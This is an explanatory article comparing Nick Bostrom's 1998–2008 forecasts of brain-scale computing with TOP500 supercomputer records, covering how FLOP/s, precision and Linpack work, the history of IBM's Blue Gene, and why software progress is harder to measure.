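# Supercomputer growth since the predictions of the early 2000s, and why software progress is harder to measure

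## What was predicted in 2000 and how computing progress is measured

On 28 August 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom added a postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), a paper on when machines might become more intelligent than people. He wrote that progress seemed "somewhat faster than expected, at least on the hardware front", and added, "Software progress is more difficult to quantify."

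Forecasters of the period focused on hardware because they could extrapolate its growth. They estimated how many operations the human brain performs each second, then extended the recent growth in computer speed to find the year when computers would match it. Bostrom used two estimates: 10^14 operations per second, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the retina, and 10^17, from a count of the signals passing between all the brain's neurons. On those estimates, supercomputers would match the brain between 2004 and 2024. Bostrom had no such trend to extend for software. He looked to neuroscience for the basic principles and gave "a wild guess" of fifteen years for learning enough of them.

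### Counting operations

A computer's speed can be measured in operations per second (ops), where an operation is one elementary step of calculation. Supercomputer builders use FLOP/s, which counts only calculations on floating-point numbers, meaning numbers with a fractional part. A gigaflop is 10^9 FLOP/s, a teraflop 10^12, a petaflop 10^15 and an exaflop 10^18.

Brain estimates use the looser unit. Bostrom reached 10^17 by multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the bits per signal, which strictly gives bits per second. Comparing that figure with a supercomputer's speed assumes that one bit crossing a synapse is equivalent to about one arithmetic operation. This assumption is crude, but it is probably not the largest source of error, since the two brain estimates already differ by a factor of a thousand.

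There are two ways to get the number for computers. The first is to calculate peak performance from the hardware's specifications. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an Intel Itanium 2 chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and can finish four floating-point operations per cycle. Its peak is therefore 6 gigaflops. No program will exceed that figure, and most fall well short of it.

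Measured performance comes from running a program. Since 1993, the twice-yearly TOP500 list has ranked the 500 fastest computers with a submitted result by their speed on a test called Linpack. In this test, a computer solves a large dense system of linear equations, meaning one in which almost every equation involves almost every unknown. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains that the list's editors insisted on measured values to keep out "often outlandish" estimates for machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. They picked Linpack largely because so many people had already run it. A rival set of tests, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, was closer to real scientific work but had results for no more than 40 percent of the machines.

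The editors calculate the number of operations in a Linpack run from a formula instead of counting them. A system with n unknowns takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the score. ASCI White, the IBM machine that led the list in late 2000, solved a system of 430,000 unknowns. That takes about 5.3 × 10^16 operations, so at its score of 4.9 teraflops the run must have lasted about three hours. The score was 44 percent of the machine's theoretical peak of 11.1 teraflops. A year later, with the same 7,424 processors and the same peak, it scored 7.2 teraflops. The new run used a larger system of equations, and better tuning probably helped too, since even a hardware score depends partly on software.

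The gap between peak and measured speed varies between machines. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with a measured speed of 2.198 exaflops, about 80 percent of its 2.736-exaflop peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It still led the November list, and TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten.

Computers score well on Linpack because its calculation is very regular, and TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* acknowledges that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance. On HPCG, a test that more closely resembles data-heavy scientific programs, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, one percent of its Linpack score. LineShine leads both rankings, but Fugaku, a Japanese machine, is ninth on Linpack and third on HPCG.

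### Numerical precision

A FLOP/s figure also depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process more of them in the same time. Linpack results for the TOP500 must use 64-bit arithmetic, but many AI programs can tolerate less exact numbers. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) contrasts scientific simulation, which needs 64-bit accuracy for most of its data, with machine learning, which achieves the desired results at 32 bits and increasingly at fewer. The specifications NVIDIA publishes for its Rubin chip show how much the number of bits affects speed.

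| Bits per number | Peak speed of one Rubin chip |
|---|---|
| 64 | 33 teraflops |
| 32 | 130 teraflops |
| 16 | 4,000 teraflops |
| 8 | 17,500 teraflops |
| 4 | 35,000 teraflops |

The same chip is a thousand times faster at 4-bit arithmetic than at 64-bit. A 64-bit score from 2000 and an 8-bit figure for a present-day AI machine therefore count different kinds of operations, even though both are given in FLOP/s.

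A variant of Linpack called HPL-MxP lets computers do most of the arithmetic at low precision and then correct the answer to 64-bit accuracy. Its score is the number of operations the 64-bit method would have needed, divided by the time the mixed method took. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reaches 16.7 exaflops this way, compared with 1.809 on ordinary Linpack. LineShine, which has no special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, reaches only 7.92 and drops to fourth. Lockwood objects in *HPL MxP* that halving the precision of the main step roughly doubles the score, though the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. The organisers have since set a minimum of 16 bits.

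### Four meanings of hardware progress

Even when the unit and the test are settled, "hardware progress" can mean growth in the speed of the fastest machine, speed per dollar, speed per chip or total installed computing. These can grow at different rates.

The speed of the fastest machine is the easiest measure to look up, but it depends on spending as well as engineering. Bostrom pointed out in the original paper that a government that wants a faster computer can buy more chips.

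Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, so a larger budget alone doesn't raise it. Bostrom mentions two American government orders from the late 1990s, one for a 3-teraops machine at $94 million and a later one for 10 teraops at $85 million. The later order was for 3.3 times the speed and, ignoring inflation, about 3.7 times the speed per dollar. In the August 2000 postscript, Bostrom recommends price-performance as the measure that matters for forecasting and suggests asking how much computing $100 million will buy. Yet his evidence that hardware was ahead of schedule is IBM's plan for a single very fast computer, Blue Gene, for which he gives no price.

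Speed per chip doesn't account for the number of chips or the money spent. *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing*, written in about 2001 by the TOP500 editors Dongarra and Meuer with colleagues, reported that the performance of listed machines was growing by a factor of 1.82 a year. The number of processors per machine grew by a factor of 1.30 a year and the speed of each processor by 1.40 (1.30 × 1.40 = 1.82). The paper gave the Moore's law prediction as 1.58 a year. Individual processors were therefore improving more slowly than Moore's law predicted, while whole machines were improving faster because builders kept adding processors. This trend weakened after 2008.

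Total installed computing power is the sum over all machines. On the first TOP500 list, in 1993, the leading computer had 59.7 gigaflops out of a total of 1.17 teraflops, or about 5 percent. *Exponential Technologies* (Simon, 2025) gives figures of 1.7 exaflops for the leader out of a total of 11.7, or about 15 percent. The top machine had grown roughly three times as much as the list's total. The list also does not cover every machine. Simon, one of the list's editors, names the lack of data on the largest cloud companies and "AI factories" as a current problem. Those companies own many of the biggest AI clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips at one site, used to train or run AI models.

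### Moore's law and doubling times

People who talk about hardware progress usually invoke Moore's law, which does not make clear which of the four measures they mean. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the original projection in 1965 in the trade magazine Electronics. It concerned the number of components on a chip at the point where each component is cheapest to make, not the speed of computers. That number had been doubling about once a year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based the projection on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964.

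Bostrom's paper opens its hardware section by stating that processor speed doubles every eighteen months, but an attached note begins, "It is not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says." According to the note, the doubling time is ambiguous because Moore gave one year in 1965 and two years in 1975, and the actual figure had varied since. The quantity being doubled is also ambiguous, because Moore wrote about density while others used the law for speed. Bostrom therefore restated the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar and kept the old name.

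That is a sensible quantity for a forecaster to choose. Keeping the name is more questionable, because a law whose content changes is hard to refute. Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law came to look so accurate because people revised it to fit as the industry changed, so what passes for one prediction is a series of different ones. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, similarly describes how people extended a claim about manufacturing costs to processor performance, then to economics and social development. Strictly, Moore's law is the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, but the name is also used loosely for any steady exponential growth in computing power, so a reader has to check which one a writer means.

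The doubling time makes such claims comparable. If a quantity grows steadily from an initial to a final value over a time t, its doubling time is

T = t / log₂(final / initial)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that occurred. Suppose a laboratory replaces a 5-teraflop computer with an 80-teraflop one six years later. The ratio of their speeds is 16, which is four doublings, so the doubling time T is 6 / 4 = 1.5 years.

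Small differences in the doubling time T lead to large differences in growth over time. In *More on Moore's Law*, Brenner (2001) noticed that a published chart of Intel processors showed a doubling time of about 26 months, while its caption implied 18. Over ten years, a 26-month doubling time gives about 25-fold growth, and an 18-month one gives about 100-fold. The doubling time also depends on what is measured. By the same formula, the growth rates that Dongarra and colleagues reported convert to doubling times of 14 months for whole machines and 25 months for single processors, from the same list over the same years.

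The calculation uses only two readings, so it can be badly misleading over short periods. Between 1999 and 2000, the peak speed of the leading machine in TOP500's historical table rose from 3.2 to 11.1 teraflops, a doubling time of under seven months. The measured speeds of the same two machines, 2.4 and 4.9 teraflops, give a doubling time of eleven months. Using a longer period reduces this problem, provided growth was steady.

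### What a measure of software needs

The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed result. If a new program gets the same answer with a tenth of the operations, efficiency has risen tenfold. This measure leaves out programs that do something no earlier program could do, because there is no baseline to compare them with.

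The TOP500 deliberately excludes gains of this kind. Its rules require one method of solving the equations, a systematic version of the school technique of eliminating unknowns one at a time, and forbid faster ones. The scoring formula counts (2/3)n³ operations however many the program actually performs, so a program that needed fewer would finish sooner and make the machine appear faster than it is. Fixing the method makes scores comparable between computers, but Strohmaier and colleagues say it also means the list cannot be used to study how algorithms have improved. They considered ranking machines by time to solution, which does allow algorithms to be compared, but rejected it as hard to define properly and too specific to each field.

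Strassen's method for multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), one of the forbidden shortcuts, shows what a software comparison has to specify. The ordinary method can split a large multiplication into eight smaller ones. Strassen's method needs only seven, plus some extra additions, and a program can repeat this split inside each smaller multiplication. Counting only multiplications, one round saves an eighth of the work and ten rounds save almost three quarters. The gain therefore depends on the size of the task, which is called scale dependence. It also depends on the accuracy required, because according to TOP500 the numerical error can be 10 to 100 times greater than with the ordinary method.

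The original Linpack software wastes time moving data in and out of memory. A later package, LAPACK, reorganises the work to avoid this, and how much time it saves depends on how the computer's memory is built.

Anyone can compare a FLOP/s score with thousands of others once its precision and test are stated. A figure for algorithmic efficiency applies only to one task, at one level of quality, and often to one kind of machine. Forecasters still combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a laboratory performs ten times as many operations as it did in the reference year, and its programs need a tenth as many for the same result, its effective compute has risen a hundredfold. The laboratory can count the increase in operations, but the efficiency gain depends on which result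 it chose to hold fixed.

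## Nick Bostrom's brain-scale forecast and IBM's Blue Gene

The hardware forecast in Bostrom's paper is specific enough to check against the TOP500 lists. Bostrom put the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He assumed that the record speed would double every 12 or 18 months, and calculated when it would reach 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, his two estimates of the brain's processing power.

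Bostrom's starting speed of 1.5 teraflops falls between the measured and peak speeds of the machine, ASCI Red, which Intel had built for Sandia National Laboratories. TOP500's *ASCI Red* gives those speeds as 1.338 and 1.830 teraflops. Using either figure instead would move the forecast dates by about five months at most.

### Two estimates of the brain

The higher estimate counts signals. Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another). Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains about 5 bits:

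10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this down to 10^17 and treated it as close to an upper limit because of redundancy in the brain. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the background noise, so a computer might do the same job without reproducing every signal. He also considered that the figure might be too low. The exact timing of its inputs can decide whether a neuron fires, and a simulation that advances in steps of one millisecond instead of ten would need ten times as many operations. Bostrom kept the figure, partly because his other inputs looked too high and partly because a tenfold error, equal to 3.3 doublings in computing power, would delay the forecast by only three to five years.

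The lower estimate, by Moravec, starts from nervous tissue whose function engineers can already reproduce. The retina detects edges in an image, and robot-vision programs do the same with a known amount of computation. As Bostrom describes the method, Moravec works out how much computation replaces one neuron, then multiplies by the number of neurons in the brain. This gives 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain, or 1,000 per neuron. The rounded upper estimate is a million per neuron.

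The estimate works only if the retina is typical of the brain. Bostrom thought any error would probably make the estimate too high, since finding edges is a simple task that evolution has probably optimised well, while the cortex may be more wasteful. That is a guess about evolution, though he later reported that a similar calculation for early auditory processing also gave 10^14.

A computer that performs 10^14 operations per second is enough only if programmers know how to replace a group of about 1,000 neurons with a program that does the same work using much less computation. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody yet understood the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, well enough to do so. He also saw that people might have to build a whole artificial brain before they learned how, which would be too late to help build the first one. Much of the thousandfold gap between the two hardware estimates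 therefore comes from uncertainty about software.

### Recomputing the dates

Reaching 10^14 from the starting speed takes 6.06 doublings, which is 6.1 years if speed doubles every 12 months and 9.1 years if it doubles every 18. Counting from December 1997, the record should have reached 10^14 around January 2004 at the faster rate or January 2007 at the slower one. Bostrom gives 2004 and 2008.

Reaching 10^17 takes 16.02 doublings, which gives dates of about the start of 2014 and the start of 2022. Bostrom gives "about 2015 or 2024", as did his draft of 10 December 1997 (Bostrom 1997). His dates match the unrounded target of 2.5 × 10^17, which takes 17.35 doublings and would be reached in spring 2015 or around the end of 2023. He probably calculated with the unrounded product and printed the rounded one. This doesn't explain his 2008 date, which is a year later than the calculated date.

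Bostrom's dates were for the best supercomputers in the world, and he noted that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines of the same speed. He also thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, although he wrote that growth might well continue after that. Both of his dates for 10^17 fall after 2012, so by his own reasoning they deserve less confidence than the dates for 10^14.

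### Was hardware ahead of schedule in 2000?

Bostrom added four postscripts between 1998 and 2008. The first, in October 1998, reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a 10-teraops machine from IBM for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, to arrive in 2000. He judged this in line with Moore's law "or possibly slightly more rapid". The 18-month curve stood at 4.8 teraops in mid-2000 and the 12-month curve at 8.5, so the order was a little ahead of both.

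The installed machines did not support Bostrom's remark, in his second postscript of August 2000, that hardware was ahead of expectations. ASCI Red was first on the June 2000 list, with a measured 2.38 teraflops (TOP500, 2000). IBM's ASCI Blue-Pacific had the highest peak speed among the leaders, at 3.86 teraflops. Both figures were below even the slower curve. ASCI Red had led every list since June 1997, and Intel had kept it competitive by replacing its 200-megahertz processors with 333-megahertz ones, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. Between November 1997 and June 2000, the measured record had a doubling time of 37 months.

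ASCI White, the machine from the first postscript, joined the TOP500 list in November 2000. Parallel.ru's copy of that list, *Top500* (2000), gives it a measured speed of 4.94 teraflops and a peak of 12.29. The measured speed was below the slower curve, then at 5.8 teraflops, and the peak was above the faster curve, then at 11.3. (TOP500's historical table now gives a peak of 11.1 teraflops, just under the faster curve.) TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001* dates an improved score of 7.2 teraflops to June 2001, which was still slightly below the slower curve's 7.6.

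Bostrom was probably thinking of peak speeds. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), an article for the journal *Futures*, put the most powerful supercomputer at about 10 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^13 operations per second. That is close to ASCI White's peak and twice its Linpack score. One could therefore argue that hardware was on schedule, if one counted a machine that had not yet entered the list and used its theoretical speed.

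But the postscript relied on Blue Gene, not ASCI White, and IBM expected Blue Gene to exceed 10^15 operations per second in about 2005. Bostrom's curves reached that speed in spring 2007 at the earliest, or at the start of 2012 with the longer doubling time. IT World Canada's *Blue Gene to bridge petaflop performance* made a similar comparison, with a petaflop 15 years away under Moore's law but about five under IBM's plan. In August 2000, hardware was ahead of expectations only if IBM kept to that plan.

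### What happened to Blue Gene

IBM announced the Blue Gene project on 6 December 1999, according to *Petaflop computer* (2000). It was to last five years and cost $100 million. The computer would first simulate how proteins fold into their working shapes, a process that takes about a millisecond in nature. An IBM researcher told IT World Canada that existing computers usually needed a year or more for a typical protein simulation.

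*Simplicity makes for superfast computing* (Peterson, 1999) describes IBM's plan for a machine with about a million very simple processors. Each would have 57 built-in instructions instead of the usual several hundred, and would handle eight tasks at once. IBM planned to put 32 processors on each of 32,000 chips, with memory next to them, because moving data between separate chips takes time and power. The layout was still changing the following year. *Blue Gene* (Warren, 2000) describes 25 processors on each of about 40,000 chips, again about a million in total. Each processor was to run at one gigaflop, giving the whole machine a speed of about 10^15 floating-point operations per second.

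The planned speed therefore came from the number of processors and not from the speed of any one of them. This makes a computer harder to use. *Petaflops Computing*, an article published shortly before Blue Gene's first machine was due, explains the problem with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs on many processors than on one:

speed-up = 1 / (S + (1 − S) / N)

N is the number of processors, and S is the fraction of the program that only one processor can work on at a time. If S is 1 percent, the program can never run more than 100 times faster, however many processors the machine has. To get half the benefit of a million processors, S must be about one in a million. The same article estimates that a petaflop machine made from the ordinary microprocessors of the time would need 200,000 of them, and that these alone would use as much electricity as 10,000 American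 homes.

In November 2001 IBM added a more conservative machine, Blue Gene/L, to its plans. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2001) told its staff that it and IBM would jointly design the computer, which would be at least 15 times faster than any then in use. Computerworld reported a planned speed of about 200 teraflops in 2005, with the original Blue Gene still due by 2004. A year after the announcement, the Department of Energy gave IBM a contract for Blue Gene/L and one other supercomputer. By then Blue Gene/L's planned peak speed had risen to about 360 teraflops.

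Blue Gene/L still used many modest processors, but they came from an existing family, in a low-power version of the PowerPC developed for embedded devices. *An Overview of the BlueGene/L Supercomputer* describes a design with 65,536 nodes, each built around a single chip that combines several parts of a computer. Each node had two processors running at 700 million cycles per second, and each processor could finish four floating-point operations per cycle. Together, these figures give 367 teraflops, slightly above the 360 that the project quoted.

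The project remained risky even in this form. When the first chips arrived in 2003, *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003) compared it with large scientific projects that had ended as white elephants. Crease also noted that IBM was limiting the risk by using existing technology where it could and recruiting users outside biology. After a prototype of Blue Gene/L appeared on the November 2003 list, its chief architect, Al Gara, told eWeek about the project's next steps. By then, the petaflop goal had moved to a successor, Blue Gene/P.

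Blue Gene/L arrived on time. It reached 136.8 teraflops in June 2005, when it was half complete, and 280.6 teraflops when it was finished later that year, according to InformationWeek's *IBM Supercomputer Hits New Top Speed As Competition Looms*. IBM now gives the 280-teraflop speed alongside the date 29 September 2004, but that is when an earlier, smaller version took the speed record. In 2005, the fastest Blue Gene had 28 percent of the speed that Bostrom had cited in 2000, or 37 percent if measured by peak speed.

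Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *IBM Triples Performance of World* described Blue Gene/P as a system that could grow to exceed a petaflop. Another IBM machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached a petaflop first, with a measured speed of 1.026 petaflops on the June 2008 list. That was about three years after the date in Bostrom's postscript, a year later than the 12-month curve predicted, and more than three years earlier than the 18-month curve predicted. IBM's plan was wrong about Blue Gene, but hardware was still growing within the range Bostrom had given before he heard of the plan.

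### Scoring the two curves

The table compares Bostrom's curves, both starting from 1.5 teraops in December 1997, with the measured speed of the leading machine on selected TOP500 lists.

| List | Leading machine | Measured speed | 18-month curve | 12-month curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | ASCI Red | 2.4 teraflops | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| November 2000 | ASCI White | 4.9 teraflops | 5.8 | 11.3 |
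| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | 35.9 teraflops | 12 | 34 |
| November 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 280.6 teraflops | 58 | 362 |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 petaflops | 0.19 | 2.2 |
| June 2018 | Summit | 122 petaflops | 20 | 2,200 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 exaflops | 0.95 | 760 |

The half-finished Blue Gene/L took the record past 10^14 in 2005, within both Bostrom's range of 2004 to 2008 and the recomputed range of 2004 to 2007. In the third postscript, dated 30 October 2005, Bostrom noted that the record had exceeded Moravec's estimate.

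The fastest supercomputer's measured speed passed 10^17 operations per second in June 2018, when Summit, an IBM machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, scored 122 petaflops. That date is almost exactly in the middle of the recomputed range of 2014 to 2022. The forecast also holds under other reasonable ways of scoring it. By peak speed, the date is June 2016, when China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak of 125 petaflops and a measured speed of 93. If the target is the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17, the date is June 2020, when Japan's Fugaku scored 416 petaflops, which is within Bostrom's published range of 2015 to 2024.

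The forecast's range was generous. Any steady doubling time from 12 to 18 months would have counted as a success, and by June 2018 the faster curve was more than a hundred times higher than the slower one. Still, the forecast could have failed. With Moore's 1975 doubling time of two years, the record would not have reached 10^17 until about the end of 2029.

Even with a two-year doubling time, which he called conservative, Bostrom predicted in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the record would reach the upper brain estimate "before 2019". That date depends on Blue Gene reaching 10^15 in 2005, which puts the upper estimate in 2018. Starting from the 10^13 that he gave for the fastest machine of 2000, the same doubling time gives 2026 or 2027. Summit met the prediction with six months to spare, but only because the doubling time from Roadrunner to Summit was about 17 months instead of 24,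 which made up for the petaflop arriving three years late.

On the November 2026 list, the record is between the two curves and much nearer the slower one. LineShine's score is 2.3 times what the 18-month curve gives and about 1/350 of what the 12-month curve gives. The doubling time has averaged about 17 months since December 1997, but it was about 13 months until late 2005 and has been almost 20 months since then.

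The slower curve has been the safer guide, and LineShine would remain above it until the second half of 2028 even if nobody built a faster machine. A forecaster in 2005 could easily have chosen the faster curve, because Japan's Earth Simulator had briefly put the record above it in June 2002 and Blue Gene/L's peak speed in 2005 was almost exactly on it. By 2026 that forecast would have been off by more than two orders of magnitude. Neither comparison should count heavily against Bostrom, who had said that the law was a poor guide after 2012.

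Price-performance, Bostrom's preferred measure, gives a similar answer for the years around Blue Gene, though the data are rough. At the price of the 1998 order, $100 million would have bought about 12 teraops for delivery in 2000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *IBM to Build World’s Fastest Supercomputers for U.S. Department of Energy* (2002) put the contract for Blue Gene/L and its companion at $290 million for a combined peak of 460 teraflops, or about 159 teraflops per $100 million. If the deliveries were five years apart, the doubling time is 16 months, ignoring inflation. eWeek priced Blue Gene/L alone at $100 million, which would shorten the doubling time to 12 months. On either figure, hardware was improving about as fast as Bostrom had forecast, but not faster.

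The comparison so far covers only growth in operations per second. Whether a computer performing 10^14 or 10^17 of them has the processing power of a brain is a separate question, and the third postscript shows how much the estimate could change. In 2005 IBM and the Swiss university EPFL began the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons from the neocortex in much more biological detail. Its computer ran at 22.8 teraflops. Bostrom scaled this up to a whole brain and got about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200 times his upper estimate. Even that may be too low, because it corresponds to a million columns, or 10^10 neurons, and his own count for the brain was ten times larger.

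LineShine reaches about a ninth of the 2 × 10^19 figure. If a brain simulation needed that much detail, brain-scale hardware would still not exist, and Bostrom's expectation that it would "likely exist" by 2025 would be wrong. He thought most of the detail was unnecessary, and treated a successful simulation as evidence of an upper bound on the computing power needed. The TOP500 can't show how much is needed, because that depends on what a program can leave out and still do what a brain does.

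### The fifteen-year guess about software

Bostrom expected the software to come from copying the brain's general method of learning, not from programming intelligence by hand. A machine would need sensory input, rules by which its network learns, and a suitable initial structure. He considered input easy because cameras and microphones already existed, and he thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. The initial structure worried him more. If genes specify a separate, complicated circuit for every mental ability, neuroscientists would have to discover a huge amount before anyone could build a copy.

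His main evidence against this was the flexibility of the cortex. When researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that region became sensitive to visual features. Other researchers found that people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the same tissue can learn either job, its initial structure may be fairly simple and general. This is a good reason to think that less is left to discover than it seems, but it isn't a measure of how fast researchers are discovering it.

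Bostrom based his estimate of the rate of progress only on a comparison of two periods. Computational neuroscience, the study of how brains process information, had barely existed in 1982. A great deal had happened in the fifteen years since, and better instruments were on the way, so he guessed that another fifteen years, until 2012, would be enough. The 1997 draft has the same guess in almost the same words.

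It is hard to say whether Bostrom was right, because his forecast could be called a hit for its timing or a miss for the method it expected. Networks loosely inspired by the brain began to learn difficult tasks in 2012, the year he had named. One of them won a leading image-recognition contest that year by a wide margin, and the large AI systems of 2026 descend from that line of work. These networks learn by backpropagation, a method that adjusts each connection according to its contribution to the error. Bostrom had described backpropagation as biologically unrealistic and said it did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. He predicted that neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain to copy its principles, but engineers made much of their progress without that knowledge.

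No measurement would decide between these verdicts. For hardware, readers can see how much each disagreement over numbers matters. The choice between peak and measured speed moved the date for 10^17 by two years, and rounding the brain estimate moved it by another two. The software forecast has no starting value, because nobody had measured what fraction of the necessary neuroscience was known in 1997. It also has no growth rate, and nobody can check its threshold, "enough", in advance.

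The obvious test is to build a machine from what neuroscientists know and see whether it works, but a failure would be ambiguous because the hardware might be at fault. Bostrom used this argument to explain why AI stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers' computers then ran at about 10^6 operations per second, which he thought was far too slow for human-like performance, whatever the program. He may well be right, but then the failures of those decades are weak evidence of how good the software was.

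In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom dropped the fifteen-year figure. He wrote that the time needed for the software was "harder to analyse in a rigorous way" than the time needed for the hardware, and pointed out that this applied equally to people confident that AI would take an extremely long time. He described two possible routes: learning the brain's principles, or scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate it without understanding how it thinks. He did not give a rate of progress for either. He concluded that people should take seriously the possibility of having all the necessary parts within fifty years.

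Bostrom later became even less definite about dates. In the fourth postscript, in March 2008, he explained that he had meant to present a case for superintelligence by 2033, not to predict it, and put the probability at less than 50 percent. By then, ten years of new TOP500 hardware figures were available. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he left open whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries.

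## The TOP500 trend line and the slowdown after 2008

The TOP500's editors also made forecasts from their lists. They plotted the Linpack scores on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. They then fitted a separate line to the scores at each of several ranks and extended it until it crossed a round number.

### From teraflop to petaflop

In *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (1999), Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues used six years of lists to forecast the first 100-teraflop computer by 2005 and the first petaflop computer around 2009. They also expected that by 2005 a computer would need at least one teraflop to make the list. Meuer, a co-author, had announced that last forecast at a conference in 1997, when only ASCI Red was that fast. He later said that many in the audience probably thought he was crazy (HPCwire, *A Decade and a Half of the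 TOP500*, 2008).

The two forecasts for 2005 came true in June of that year, when Blue Gene/L passed 100 teraflops and every computer on the list reached at least 1 teraflop. Roadrunner reached a petaflop in June 2008, slightly earlier than forecast. The editors wrote that performance was doubling every year, but their fitted growth factor for the top machine was 1.8 a year, or a doubling every 14 months. Starting from ASCI Red's 2.1 teraflops in June 1999, yearly doubling gives a petaflop in spring 2008, very close to the actual date, while the fitted rate gives late 2009.

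*The Quest for Petascale Computing* (Dongarra and Walker, 2001) gave the same dates using another year of data. It also cited a committee advising the American president, which wanted federal programmes to aim for a sustained petaflop on real applications by 2010, a harder target than a petaflop on Linpack. Dongarra and Walker did not try to predict what kind of machine would reach a petaflop. One government-funded project was designing a computer with 2,048 superconducting processors, cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero and running at about 150 gigahertz. Roadrunner instead combined conventional processors with Cell chips, whose design came from a games console.

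The computer scientist Dror Feitelson, in *The Supercomputer Industry in Light of the Top500 Data*, looked for regularities in the lists up to 2003. The score at 500th place doubled every 13.5 months and the score at 16th place every 16.6 months, while the scores at the very top were too erratic for a good estimate. Within a single list, speed fell in a regular way with rank, so that the 200th computer had a little over 60 percent of the speed of the 100th. Feitelson combined the two patterns in one formula for the speed at rank r in year t, given the speed at some other rank r₀ and year t₀:

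speed(r, t) = speed(r₀, t₀) × (r₀ / r)^0.7 × 2^((t − t₀) / 1.15)

Starting from the 500th-ranked computer of 1997, which had 9.5 gigaflops, the formula gives 1.09 teraflops for the 100th-ranked computer of 2003. The real figure was 1.14 teraflops. He had estimated the growth rate from the same lists, so this match isn't an independent test of the formula. His forecast of a petaflop "in 2008 or 2009" was an independent test, and it was correct.

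### From petaflop to exaflop

Forecasts made with the same method for the following decade were too early.

| Milestone | Forecast date | Year of forecast | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every listed computer above 1 teraflop | 2005 | 1997 and 1999 | June 2005 |
| Leader above 100 teraflops | 2005 | 1999 | June 2005 |
| Leader above 1 petaflop | about 2009 | 1999 and 2001 | June 2008 |
| Leader above 100 petaflops | 2015 or shortly after | 2005 | June 2018 |
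| Every listed computer above 1 petaflop | June 2016 | 2008 | June 2019 |
| Leader above 1 exaflop | November 2018 | 2008 | June 2022 |

Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues made the 100-petaflop forecast in *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (2005), but called it speculation. Meuer made the two 2008 forecasts, which HPCwire reported. In *The Top Trends in High Performance Computing* (2009), Gietl and Meuer hoped for an exaflop in 2019. They noted that supercomputers had reached a gigaflop in 1986, a teraflop in 1997 and a petaflop in 2008, eleven years apart. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, scored 1.102 exaflops in June 2022, three years later than that pattern implied.

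Governments' plans slipped as well. According to CIO's *U.S. wants 50x gain in solving science problems*, some people at first thought an exaflop machine was possible by 2018, but then the problems became clearer. The machine would use too much power, its programs would have to keep hundreds of millions of cores (parts of a chip that can each run a program independently) busy at once, and some of its parts would always be failing. The Next Platform reported that the American target date moved to 2020 and then to between 2023 and 2025.

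Later the Americans brought the date forward again. TOP500's *First US Exascale Supercomputer Now On Track for 2021* describes complaints that under the slower plan the US would lose its lead to other countries, since China and France were both aiming for 2020. The US Department of Energy's *Achieve Exascale Computing* (2019) also gives 2021 for the first machine. Argonne's Aurora was supposed to be that machine, but Intel had trouble making the chips. Data Center Dynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer* reports that the department now expected Frontier to be first instead.

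In *DOE documents challenges in reaching the level of exascale computing* (2014), Dongarra correctly expected the United States to reach an exaflop "around 2022". He had six more years of data than Meuer did in 2008, and by 2014 the growth rate had visibly changed.

### Where the growth rate changed

The slowdown began at the bottom of the list. According to The Next Platform (2019), the slowest computer on the June 2008 list fell very slightly below the trend, and the gap kept widening over the following years. The combined speed of all 500 computers fell below its own trend five years later, in June 2013.

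Strohmaier and colleagues reported in a 2015 article that the score of the 500th computer on the TOP500 list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and by 1.55 a year afterwards. Its doubling time therefore rose from 13 months to 19.

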